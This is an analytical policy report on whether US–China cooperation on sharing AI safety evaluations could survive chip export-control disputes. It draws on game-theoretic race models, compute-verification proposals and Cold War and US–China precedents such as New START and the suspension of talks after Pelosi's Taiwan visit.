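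The Commerce Department writes the chip rules, issued the June order and houses the main American office for testing AI models. A dispute over chips could therefore affect an access agreement without anyone deciding to link the two, for example if officials tightened controls on chips and models in the same rule. Exchanges of methods and results are less exposed to such disputes, because each country would test its own models and send only documents. But export rules can also cover software and technical information, and Commerce might one day restrict a good enough guide to elicitation.

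## How does competition over compute change the incentive to cooperate on safety?

Competition over compute changes how far one country's AI developers are ahead of the other's. In most models of technology races, that lead affects how much safety each side gives up for speed, and therefore what each would gain from an agreement to be careful. A wide lead usually makes the leader more careful, but the safety of the whole race also depends on how the follower reacts and whether it can still cause a disaster after losing.

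### How a race model works

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

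A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and building a successful AI is worth 1. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two countries know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore not try to overtake if

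s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

Compute affects both Δ and µ. Chip controls that hold the follower back raise Δ. When µ is high, capability counts for much more than skipped precautions, so a team gains little by cutting corners. If chips largely decide who wins, µ is probably high, and the race should be safer than one that a developer could win by skipping its tests. But the model assumes that the teams' capabilities stay fixed during the race, so it leaves out anything a country might do to recover after losing access to chips.

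### What shared evaluations reveal about the race

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. If the United States and China now know mainly their own capabilities, exchanging evaluation results would bring them closer to knowing each other's as well. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

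| Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | Teams know neither | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but governments can't return to that state if their developers constantly test their models. Once teams know their own capability, also learning their rival's increases the danger in some rows and reduces it in others. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If teams know both capabilities, they take large risks when the two are close.

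*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a country with a lead of k, after subtracting safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the race's *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

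When countries reveal their capabilities to each other, they compete less if they find those capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high, so disclosure usually makes the race safer.

Washington and Beijing would have to agree to exchange results before knowing whether they would show a wide or narrow gap between the two sides. They would also have to guess how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. If the next model is mostly a larger version of the last, trained on more chips, disclosure may be riskier than their general result suggests. Reporting only whether a model passed a danger threshold would limit this risk as well as leakage, since it would hide how close the two sides were.

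### Does a wider lead make the race safer?

The formula s = Δ/e supports the view that a wide lead lets the leader be cautious, but this result depends partly on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, a careless follower harms no one because it never finishes an AI.

In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the loser also affects safety, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the follower's has an independent 40% chance, for a combined risk of 46%. If a wider lead cuts the leader's risk to 2% but raises the follower's to 50%, the combined risk rises to 51%, even though the leader has become much more careful.

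*Agreements Have a Clock*, a simulation study by the economist Li Gan (2026), suggests that much depends on this assumption. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a leader and a follower both race, the chance is 80%. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7% if the first country to finish then ends the danger from the other, for instance by intervening against it. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the chance is 79%. These figures are only as reliable as the scenario, but the gap between 7% and 79% comes entirely from what happens to the follower after the first country finishes.

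In the simulation, a leader's caution can also increase the overall risk. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's own programme lowers that programme's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, leaving the follower out of the calculation. But when the follower is racing, the same cap raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

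Whether a follower cuts corners seems to depend on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower waits until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and colleagues found a related result: a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

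Some behavioural evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game rewarded unsafe development with speed and a chance to catch up, so the result applies to governments only if skipping precautions offers them the same advantages.

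A follower might also attack the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that rivals might take preventive action if they believed, even wrongly, that American AI would threaten their survival. A footnote adds that such fears could also lead to reckless development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that across 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI competition, losing blocs often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the game less stable. However, these findings rely on the recollections of three facilitators, and players faced no real consequences for starting a war.

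A wide lead can make the leader more careful but the follower more reckless. It is most likely to reduce the overall danger if hostility is moderate and the follower either waits or can't cause a catastrophe alone.

### When slowing down is in a country's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no outcome is worse than a hated rival's victory. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead allows the harm from losing control of AI, C, to be greater than the value of winning, set at 1. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that it is very uncertain.

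A simplified example shows how large C has to be for pausing to be the better choice. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning safely if both pause, and losing is worth nothing. Pausing is then worth 0.5 to each. Suppose also that a state racing against a paused rival wins 90% of the time (an invented figure). Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better once C exceeds about 2. If the loser still gets 0.3 because some of the benefits reach it, C needs to exceed only about 1.1.

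Roussel and colleagues find four possible results, depending on C and the capability gap. When C is high enough, both states pause without an agreement. When C is low, particularly if the states have similar capabilities, both race. At intermediate values of C, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, as in the stag hunt. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Chip controls that widen the gap could therefore lead the United States to slow down while China still has a reason to continue.

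In this model, a government acts on how much harm it believes a catastrophe would do. A shared evaluation that convinced both governments of a serious danger could make them more cautious, whatever else it revealed. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that concern is growing, but these are weak evidence of what either government believes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interest, because it increases several kinds of catastrophic risk, may not bring the winner lasting dominance, and makes the rival more likely to race. The doubt about dominance matters a good deal, because a country that would lose less by coming second can more easily justify a pause.

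In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down without a regulator forcing them to. At each moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is roughly the rate at which such disasters occur. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

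If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing themselves to match safety knowledge. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between them, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. This is a reason to share safety research even with a competitor, though g is fixed in the model, so firms cannot raise it.

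Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm can see its rival's model only after a delay, it may not notice that the rival has sped up until the rival has built a lead. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay that pacing can survive. With the numbers above (g of 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75), the limit is about 0.27 of the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one unit. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

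In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so information can only change that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so information also lets them respond when a rival breaks an agreement. Sharing evaluations might therefore do harm if it happens once before a race, but help if it happens regularly under an agreement. Regular sharing would help most before a model is released, when rivals know least about it. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

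### Why growing compute shortens the life of an agreement

Gan mainly considers a verified pause in frontier AI development. Both countries may keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later will have more computing power to do it with. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it complied for a year first, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the models would not have changed.

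The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a mutual pause, 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 to an open race. A country that cheats also gets 1 if the leader catches it in time. Cheating brings no gain on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. As the time available shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, the difference between a pause and an open race. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the monitoring needed costs 1.5 when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up, 18.9 months into the pause.

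| Assumption | Last month in which both sides would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

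The last row suggests that chip controls could help an agreement by keeping the follower's compute below the leader's. But limiting what the follower learns from the leader has a larger effect in the simulation. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. An elicitation guide that helped a rival improve its models could therefore shorten a pause, but joint work that only made systems safer could lengthen it by making compliance more valuable.

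Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. When Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with those from the simulation, the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching the follower cheating. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the leader still finishes first after restarting. Exchanging evaluations without a pause wouldn't have this time limit, but it wouldn't prevent either side from racing.

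### How far behind is China?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI. He gives no method, and he advocates tighter export controls. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which a typical follower is four to eight months behind. That range is a judgement about a scenario, not a measurement of China's models.

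Even an agreed number of months could mean different things. Gan distinguishes the *calendar lag*, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that copies the leader slows down as it gets closer and has less to copy. In Gan's example, the calendar lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, so one analyst could report twice the gap that another does.

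McGuire says that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year, again without explaining how he arrived at the figure. The figure understates what Chinese developers can use because it compares only production. As McGuire complains, they also buy American chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad.

Estimates of what export controls achieve are no firmer. McGuire says they have "materially slowed" China and predicts that closing the loopholes could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In Gan's simulation, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds only 1.5 months to its catch-up time. McGuire is predicting the lead in an open race, whereas Gan is measuring how long a leader could safely stop.

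They also reflect different beliefs about what drives Chinese progress. McGuire considers compute the most critical input. Gan's calibration implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, but nobody measured that share directly, and a simpler version of the calculation gives a range of 58% to 94%. If Chinese developers mostly copy, restricting chips will hold them back less than McGuire expects, though they still need compute to train on what they copy. Shared evaluations might show how far apart the two countries' models are, but not how much of the gap was due to chips.

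### Why chip controls may also help verify an agreement

A safety agreement needs something each side can check, and chips are easier to check than ideas. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and chipmaking machines those factories need. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

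Barnett describes how governments could use this concentration to limit AI development. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to those centres, and use monitoring equipment to detect prohibited training runs. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running the finished model takes only a few, so a limit on training is much easier to verify than a limit on use.

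The same records could support an exchange of evaluations. If Beijing shared test results for what it said was its most powerful model, the United States could compare the compute used to train that model with the capacity of China's known data centres. A large unexplained difference would give the United States reason to ask whether Beijing was hiding a stronger model, though it would not prove this, because companies also use chips to serve customers.

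Export controls already create some of these records. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires suppliers to monitor how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. But controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips may leave no records. If controls push China to build its own chip industry, production will become less concentrated, and Washington will have less control over the supply. Closing off rented access could also move Chinese training from foreign data centres, whose owners keep records, to domestic ones that American officials can inspect only with Beijing's permission.

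Counting chips will also become less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the limit that triggers monitoring.

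Inspection also carries a security risk. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to its rival. Inspecting military data centres, for example, could do this, and Barnett expects some states to keep inspectors out of theirs. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this risk. If governments took the risk into account, they would probably accept less monitoring than in the model, and the pause would end sooner.

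## Has cooperation between rivals survived disputes over other issues before?

Cooperation between rivals has sometimes survived disputes over other issues, but often only in part. Rivals have kept to limits on their own weapons for years after a dispute ended inspections or stopped a treaty from taking effect. Talks, visits and data exchanges have been easier to stop.

Each case below involves rivals facing a shared danger. Either a dispute over something else arose when they were cooperating on the danger or about to start, or one of them deliberately tied it to another issue. This excludes two examples that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The International Space Station has kept operating since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its partners built it to pool money and expertise. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory,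 and the United States left mainly because of how Russia applied the treaty itself.

### When Washington linked issues on purpose

Richard Nixon made linkage part of his policy towards the Soviet Union soon after he became president in 1969. In a statement in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, a US State Department collection of documents, he argued that real cooperation in one place could not last long alongside confrontation in another. He wrote that the previous administration had tried to insulate agreements from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon accepted that this might suit practical matters such as scientific exchanges, but not "the crucial issues of our day". Sharing AI safety evaluations could belong in either group, because it would be a technical exchange about a danger that both governments call serious.

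His predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had not kept all cooperation with the Soviet Union separate from other disputes. In August 1968, Johnson was about to announce talks on limiting nuclear missiles when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. He cancelled the announcement, and the talks did not begin until November 1969.

Nixon's own version of linkage was fairly flexible. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting in February 1969, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that agreement on one issue did not have to wait until the others were settled. But he expected progress in one area to influence progress in all of them, and gave the divided city of Berlin as an example.

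Linkage had mixed results. The four powers responsible for Berlin reached an agreement on the city in 1971, and Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences in May 1972. But Moscow had its own reasons to want both agreements, so it is hard to say how much linkage contributed. Nixon also wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, but Moscow kept arming North Vietnam.

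The hardest test came two weeks before the 1972 Moscow summit, when Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports. Nixon was the best-known advocate of linkage, the policy of making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on others. By that reasoning, the Soviet leaders should have cancelled the summit. They received him anyway and signed the arms agreements, which he got partly because they did not practise linkage themselves.

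### Arms limits that outlasted inspections

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. The Senate never ratified it, though it had already met strong opposition there and might have failed even without the invasion. But both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did. Despite American complaints of Soviet violations, they broadly kept to the limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

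New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lasted longer. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal chronology, reports that each country could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and that they exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. By February 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

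The two countries carried out all the inspections before March 2020, when they agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. The inspections averaged about 36 a year, the most the treaty allowed, so Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 cannot have reduced them much. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, takes both countries' implementation of the treaty through 2022 as a sign that they saw limiting their nuclear competition as a mutual interest.

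The inspections did not survive the war that began in February 2022. When the United States tried to restart them that August, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection within a day. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so only the Americans could inspect. The United States replied that nothing was stopping the Russian inspectors. In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, blaming the United States for poor relations. Vladimir Putin then suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023.

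Putin's stated reasons for suspending New START combined two kinds of linkage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia resumed treaty activities. This was enforcement linkage, although Washington's conduct in Ukraine did not breach the treaty. He also claimed that the Americans wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites to gather information that would help Ukraine attack those sites (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023)). If he believed this, there was payoff linkage too, because the war had increased the harm that information leaked from any inspection could do to Russia. The claim may have been a pretext, but Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier.

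The suspension did not get Putin what he asked for. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US negotiating team for New START, said that Washington would not change its Ukraine policy over the treaty (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia ‘Suspending’ New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty, Putin Says*). US Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss arms limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world", but Russia did not take up the offer.

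The United States retaliated in stages. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and stopped its daily notifications in June, though it voluntarily published the totals in May. American officials called these steps proportionate and reversible, and said they wanted to bring Russia back into compliance. The retaliation was much milder than permanently ending all cooperation, but it did not restore the inspections.

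The limits on weapons lasted longer. Russia and the United States both said that they would observe them until the treaty expired, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). The limits mattered, since Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the maximum. But without inspections, neither country could fully verify that the other was complying.

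In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but he apparently never replied before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*). The federation adds that budget cuts had left the American agencies that would carry out a successor treaty less able to do so, even if relations improved.

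### Sharing safety ideas between nuclear powers

Permissive action links are the locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons that American officials withheld from Pakistan. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, amid repeated crises between the two countries over Berlin and Cuba. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons, and reducing the risk of an accidental launch would make both countries safer.

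RAND argues that earlier personal contact between American and Soviet specialists made the sharing possible, and that a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar finding by Jeffrey Ding, that more complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust because explaining them can expose secrets.

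The locks are weak evidence on whether cooperation survives later disputes, though, because a dispute cannot undo a completed transfer. The same would be true of a one-off exchange of test results, but a dispute could interrupt a programme to update those results for each new model.

The United States and China have a longer record of technical work on nuclear safety. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates it to the years after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. Stanford researchers worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). That programme continued through the first two years of the trade war that began in 2018.

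Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security has done worse. The two countries opened a joint training and research centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese bodies still brought experts from both countries together there in July 2026. NTI has an interest in presenting these meetings as useful, and the experts cannot commit their governments.

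### What China suspended after Pelosi's visit

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Three days after she arrived, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2022) announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

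Joe Biden could not have ordered Pelosi to stay at home, because she belonged to a separate branch of government. His administration lost cooperation over something it had not done, as a player can after a false alarm in a repeated game. But Beijing knew who had made the trip, so better information would not have prevented the suspension.

Climate talks were the first to resume. The year before the suspension, China and the United States had agreed to reduce emissions of methane, a greenhouse gas. During the suspension their envoys, Xie Zhenhua and John Kerry, kept talking informally, but without agendas, notes or decisions (Climate Home's *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*). They needed a signal from their presidents to do more. On 14 November, 101 days after the suspension began, Biden said that Xi had agreed to resume the talks (AP's *China, US to resume climate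 talks halted after Pelosi trip* (2022)), and Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks were under way again. A UN climate summit then in progress probably gave both governments a reason to hurry.

The military and drug talks took much longer to resume. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and the defence policy talks and a new working group on drugs met in January 2024. Talks on safety at sea followed in April, and the regional military commanders spoke in September, more than two years after Beijing cancelled their channel. Deportation flights to China resumed in mid-2024.

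Relations had worsened again in the meantime. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The two countries' defence chiefs held no substantive talks until April 2024. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive incident. The comparison is fair, but Austin was calling about the balloon itself, so this was not purely a case of one dispute disrupting cooperation on another issue.

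Kimmel also cites a 2015 pledge by both governments not to steal trade secrets by hacking to benefit their companies. Washington had been preparing sanctions against Chinese firms, so a threat in one area helped to obtain a promise in another. Enforcing the pledge was harder, because it covered only theft intended to give companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, but the two countries were also in a trade war by then, which makes the effects difficult to separate. An agreement not to use shared evaluations for commercial gain would have the same weakness, because it too would depend on judging a rival's motives.

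### The cases compared

The leakage ratings in this table are rough judgements of how much the cooperation itself could expose.

| Cooperation | Dispute or threat | What stopped | What continued | Leakage | Treaty in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet locks on weapons, early 1960s | Berlin and Cuba crises | Nothing | One-off sharing of designs | Low | No |
| US–Soviet arms talks, 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Start of talks, for 15 months | Nothing to continue yet | Low | No |
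| US–Soviet arms talks, 1972 | Mining of North Vietnam's ports | Nothing | Summit and arms agreements | Low | Not yet |
| SALT II, 1980 | Invasion of Afghanistan | Ratification, for good | Limits, broadly until 1986 | Low | No |
| New START, 2014 | Annexation of Crimea | Little or nothing | Inspections, data and limits | Medium | Yes |
| New START, 2022–2026 | War in Ukraine | Inspections, data and meetings, for good | Declared limits, until expiry | High, in Russia's account | Yes |
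| US–China climate talks, 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Formal talks, for 101 days | Informal contact | Low | No |
| US–China military talks, 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Three channels, for 17 to 25 months | Some contact between defence chiefs in 2022 | Low | No |
| US–China work on drugs, 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Cooperation, for about 17 months | Little | Low | No |
| US–China defence hotline, 2023 | Balloon incident | The call; talks between defence chiefs for 14 months | Contact through diplomats | Low | No |
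| US–China cyber-theft pledge, 2015 | Threat of sanctions, later a trade war | Compliance within about three years, by US accounts | The text of the pledge | Low | No |
| US–China official nuclear-security work | General strategic competition | Official engagement | Meetings of experts | Medium | No |

### What best explains survival?

Low leakage explains some of the cases. It made the weapon locks easier to share, and Putin's complaint about inspections was at least formally about leakage. But Beijing suspended climate talks that revealed almost nothing of military value, and answering a hotline reveals even less. Keeping sensitive material out of an agreement protects the agreement if leakage becomes more damaging, but not if a government stops cooperating to make a point. Contacts that reveal little may even be convenient to suspend if the government loses little by suspending them.

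Technical staff seem to matter more for restarting cooperation than for keeping it from breaking down. Kerry and Xie could stay in touch when their governments weren't negotiating, but they could not decide anything until their presidents let them. The nuclear experts who met in July 2026 are in a similar position. They may be able to restore an official programme faster than strangers could, but nobody knows whether their governments will ask them to.

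Mutual need explains more, but the explanation is circular if an analyst infers the need from the agreement's survival. The climate case avoids this problem. China and the United States were the world's two biggest polluters before and after Pelosi's trip, so their need to cooperate did not change, yet the talks stopped for three months before resuming. Shared need did not prevent the interruption, but it probably helped to end it.

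Cooperation may also be more fragile when one side needs it more than the other. Washington was anxious to stop Chinese chemicals from reaching producers of the opioid fentanyl, and Beijing had less at stake. Beijing could therefore put pressure on Washington by withdrawing cooperation on drugs, at little loss to itself. Similarly, if one government wanted to exchange AI safety evaluations much more than the other did, the other would be tempted to suspend the exchange in the next chip dispute.

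Whether an agreement was legally binding does little to explain whether cooperation survived. SALT II's limits held for years although they were never binding, and New START's inspections ended while the treaty was still in force. New START's text helped Washington identify exactly which duties Russia had broken, but it also helped Russia justify suspending its participation. Moscow argued that American hostility contradicted the principles in the preamble and amounted to a "fundamental change of circumstances". The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, but this did not bring back the inspections.

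The clearest pattern is that disputes disrupted joint work more than commitments each government could keep alone. Each could count its own missiles and stay below a limit during a dispute, as long as it believed the other was doing roughly the same. Inspections, meetings and phone calls needed both governments, and either could end them in a day. The main exception is New START's inspections, which continued after Russia annexed Crimea. They show that joint work can survive a serious dispute if neither government suspends it to put pressure on the other. If the pattern holds for AI, each country would probably keep testing its own models during a chip dispute but might stop sending the other its results.

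### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The twelve cases in the table are not all independent. Three come from decisions that Beijing announced on a single day, and two concern the same treaty. Most of the cases are also famous, and famous cases tend to involve a dramatic collapse or a surprising success. Historians rarely hear of cooperation that officials never proposed because they expected the next dispute to wreck it. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, also notes that nobody can rerun the Cold War to see what would have happened under a different policy.

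Nuclear weapons also differ from commercial AI in ways that affect linkage. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that wants to share a test may first have to persuade a company. The company might lose customers if its model or methods were exposed, a risk that inspecting a missile base does not carry. AI developers release new models so quickly that an evaluation could be out of date before a suspended exchange resumed. A 17-month break mattered less for missile counts, which changed slowly.

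An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify than one on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and see whether one is in its silo, but they cannot judge what a model can do by looking at the computers that run it. Monitoring chips, as Barnett proposes, would be closer to monitoring uranium, but Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Governments also cannot use chip controls to recall a model that its developer has already released. Finally, governments do not yet agree on what advanced AI might do, whereas after the bombing of Hiroshima they had a common picture of what they feared.

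Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also offers a lesson. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The study also argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons.

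Most of the arms control described here was between powers that had roughly comparable arsenals or could at least destroy each other. Kimmel thinks China's present nuclear policy is a better parallel for AI, because Beijing appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while its arsenal is smaller. If so, the long life of the US–Soviet limits is weak evidence of what China would accept before it has caught up.

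## Did the US–China AI talks survive tighter chip controls?

The AI talks have survived in the sense that neither government has called them off since Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026. But by early December neither appeared to have announced that the round due in November had taken place, or that the two countries had shared any safety evaluations. An earlier attempt at official talks lapsed after one session in 2024, and it is hard to say how much chips had to do with that.

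| Date | AI talks and statements | Chips, minerals and trade |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2024 | | US revises its chip controls of October 2023 |
| 14 May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | China protests there at US "restrictions and pressure" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| December 2024 | | US tightens chip controls; China bans some mineral exports to the US |
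| January 2025 | No second round | US issues two more chip rules, one of which it never enforces |
| Oct.–Nov. 2025 | No official talks | Trade truce; China suspends its minerals ban |
| January 2026 | No official talks | US sets terms for selling H200 chips to China |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to restart talks | Reports that about ten Chinese companies may buy H200s |
| 4 June 2026 | | China objects to a US move to close chip "loopholes" |
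| 20 September 2026 | Officials discuss AI in New York | The same officials discuss trade |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the SI Dialogue and incident channel | |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | |
| 16–17 November 2026 | | US restricts remote access to chips; China threatens countermeasures |
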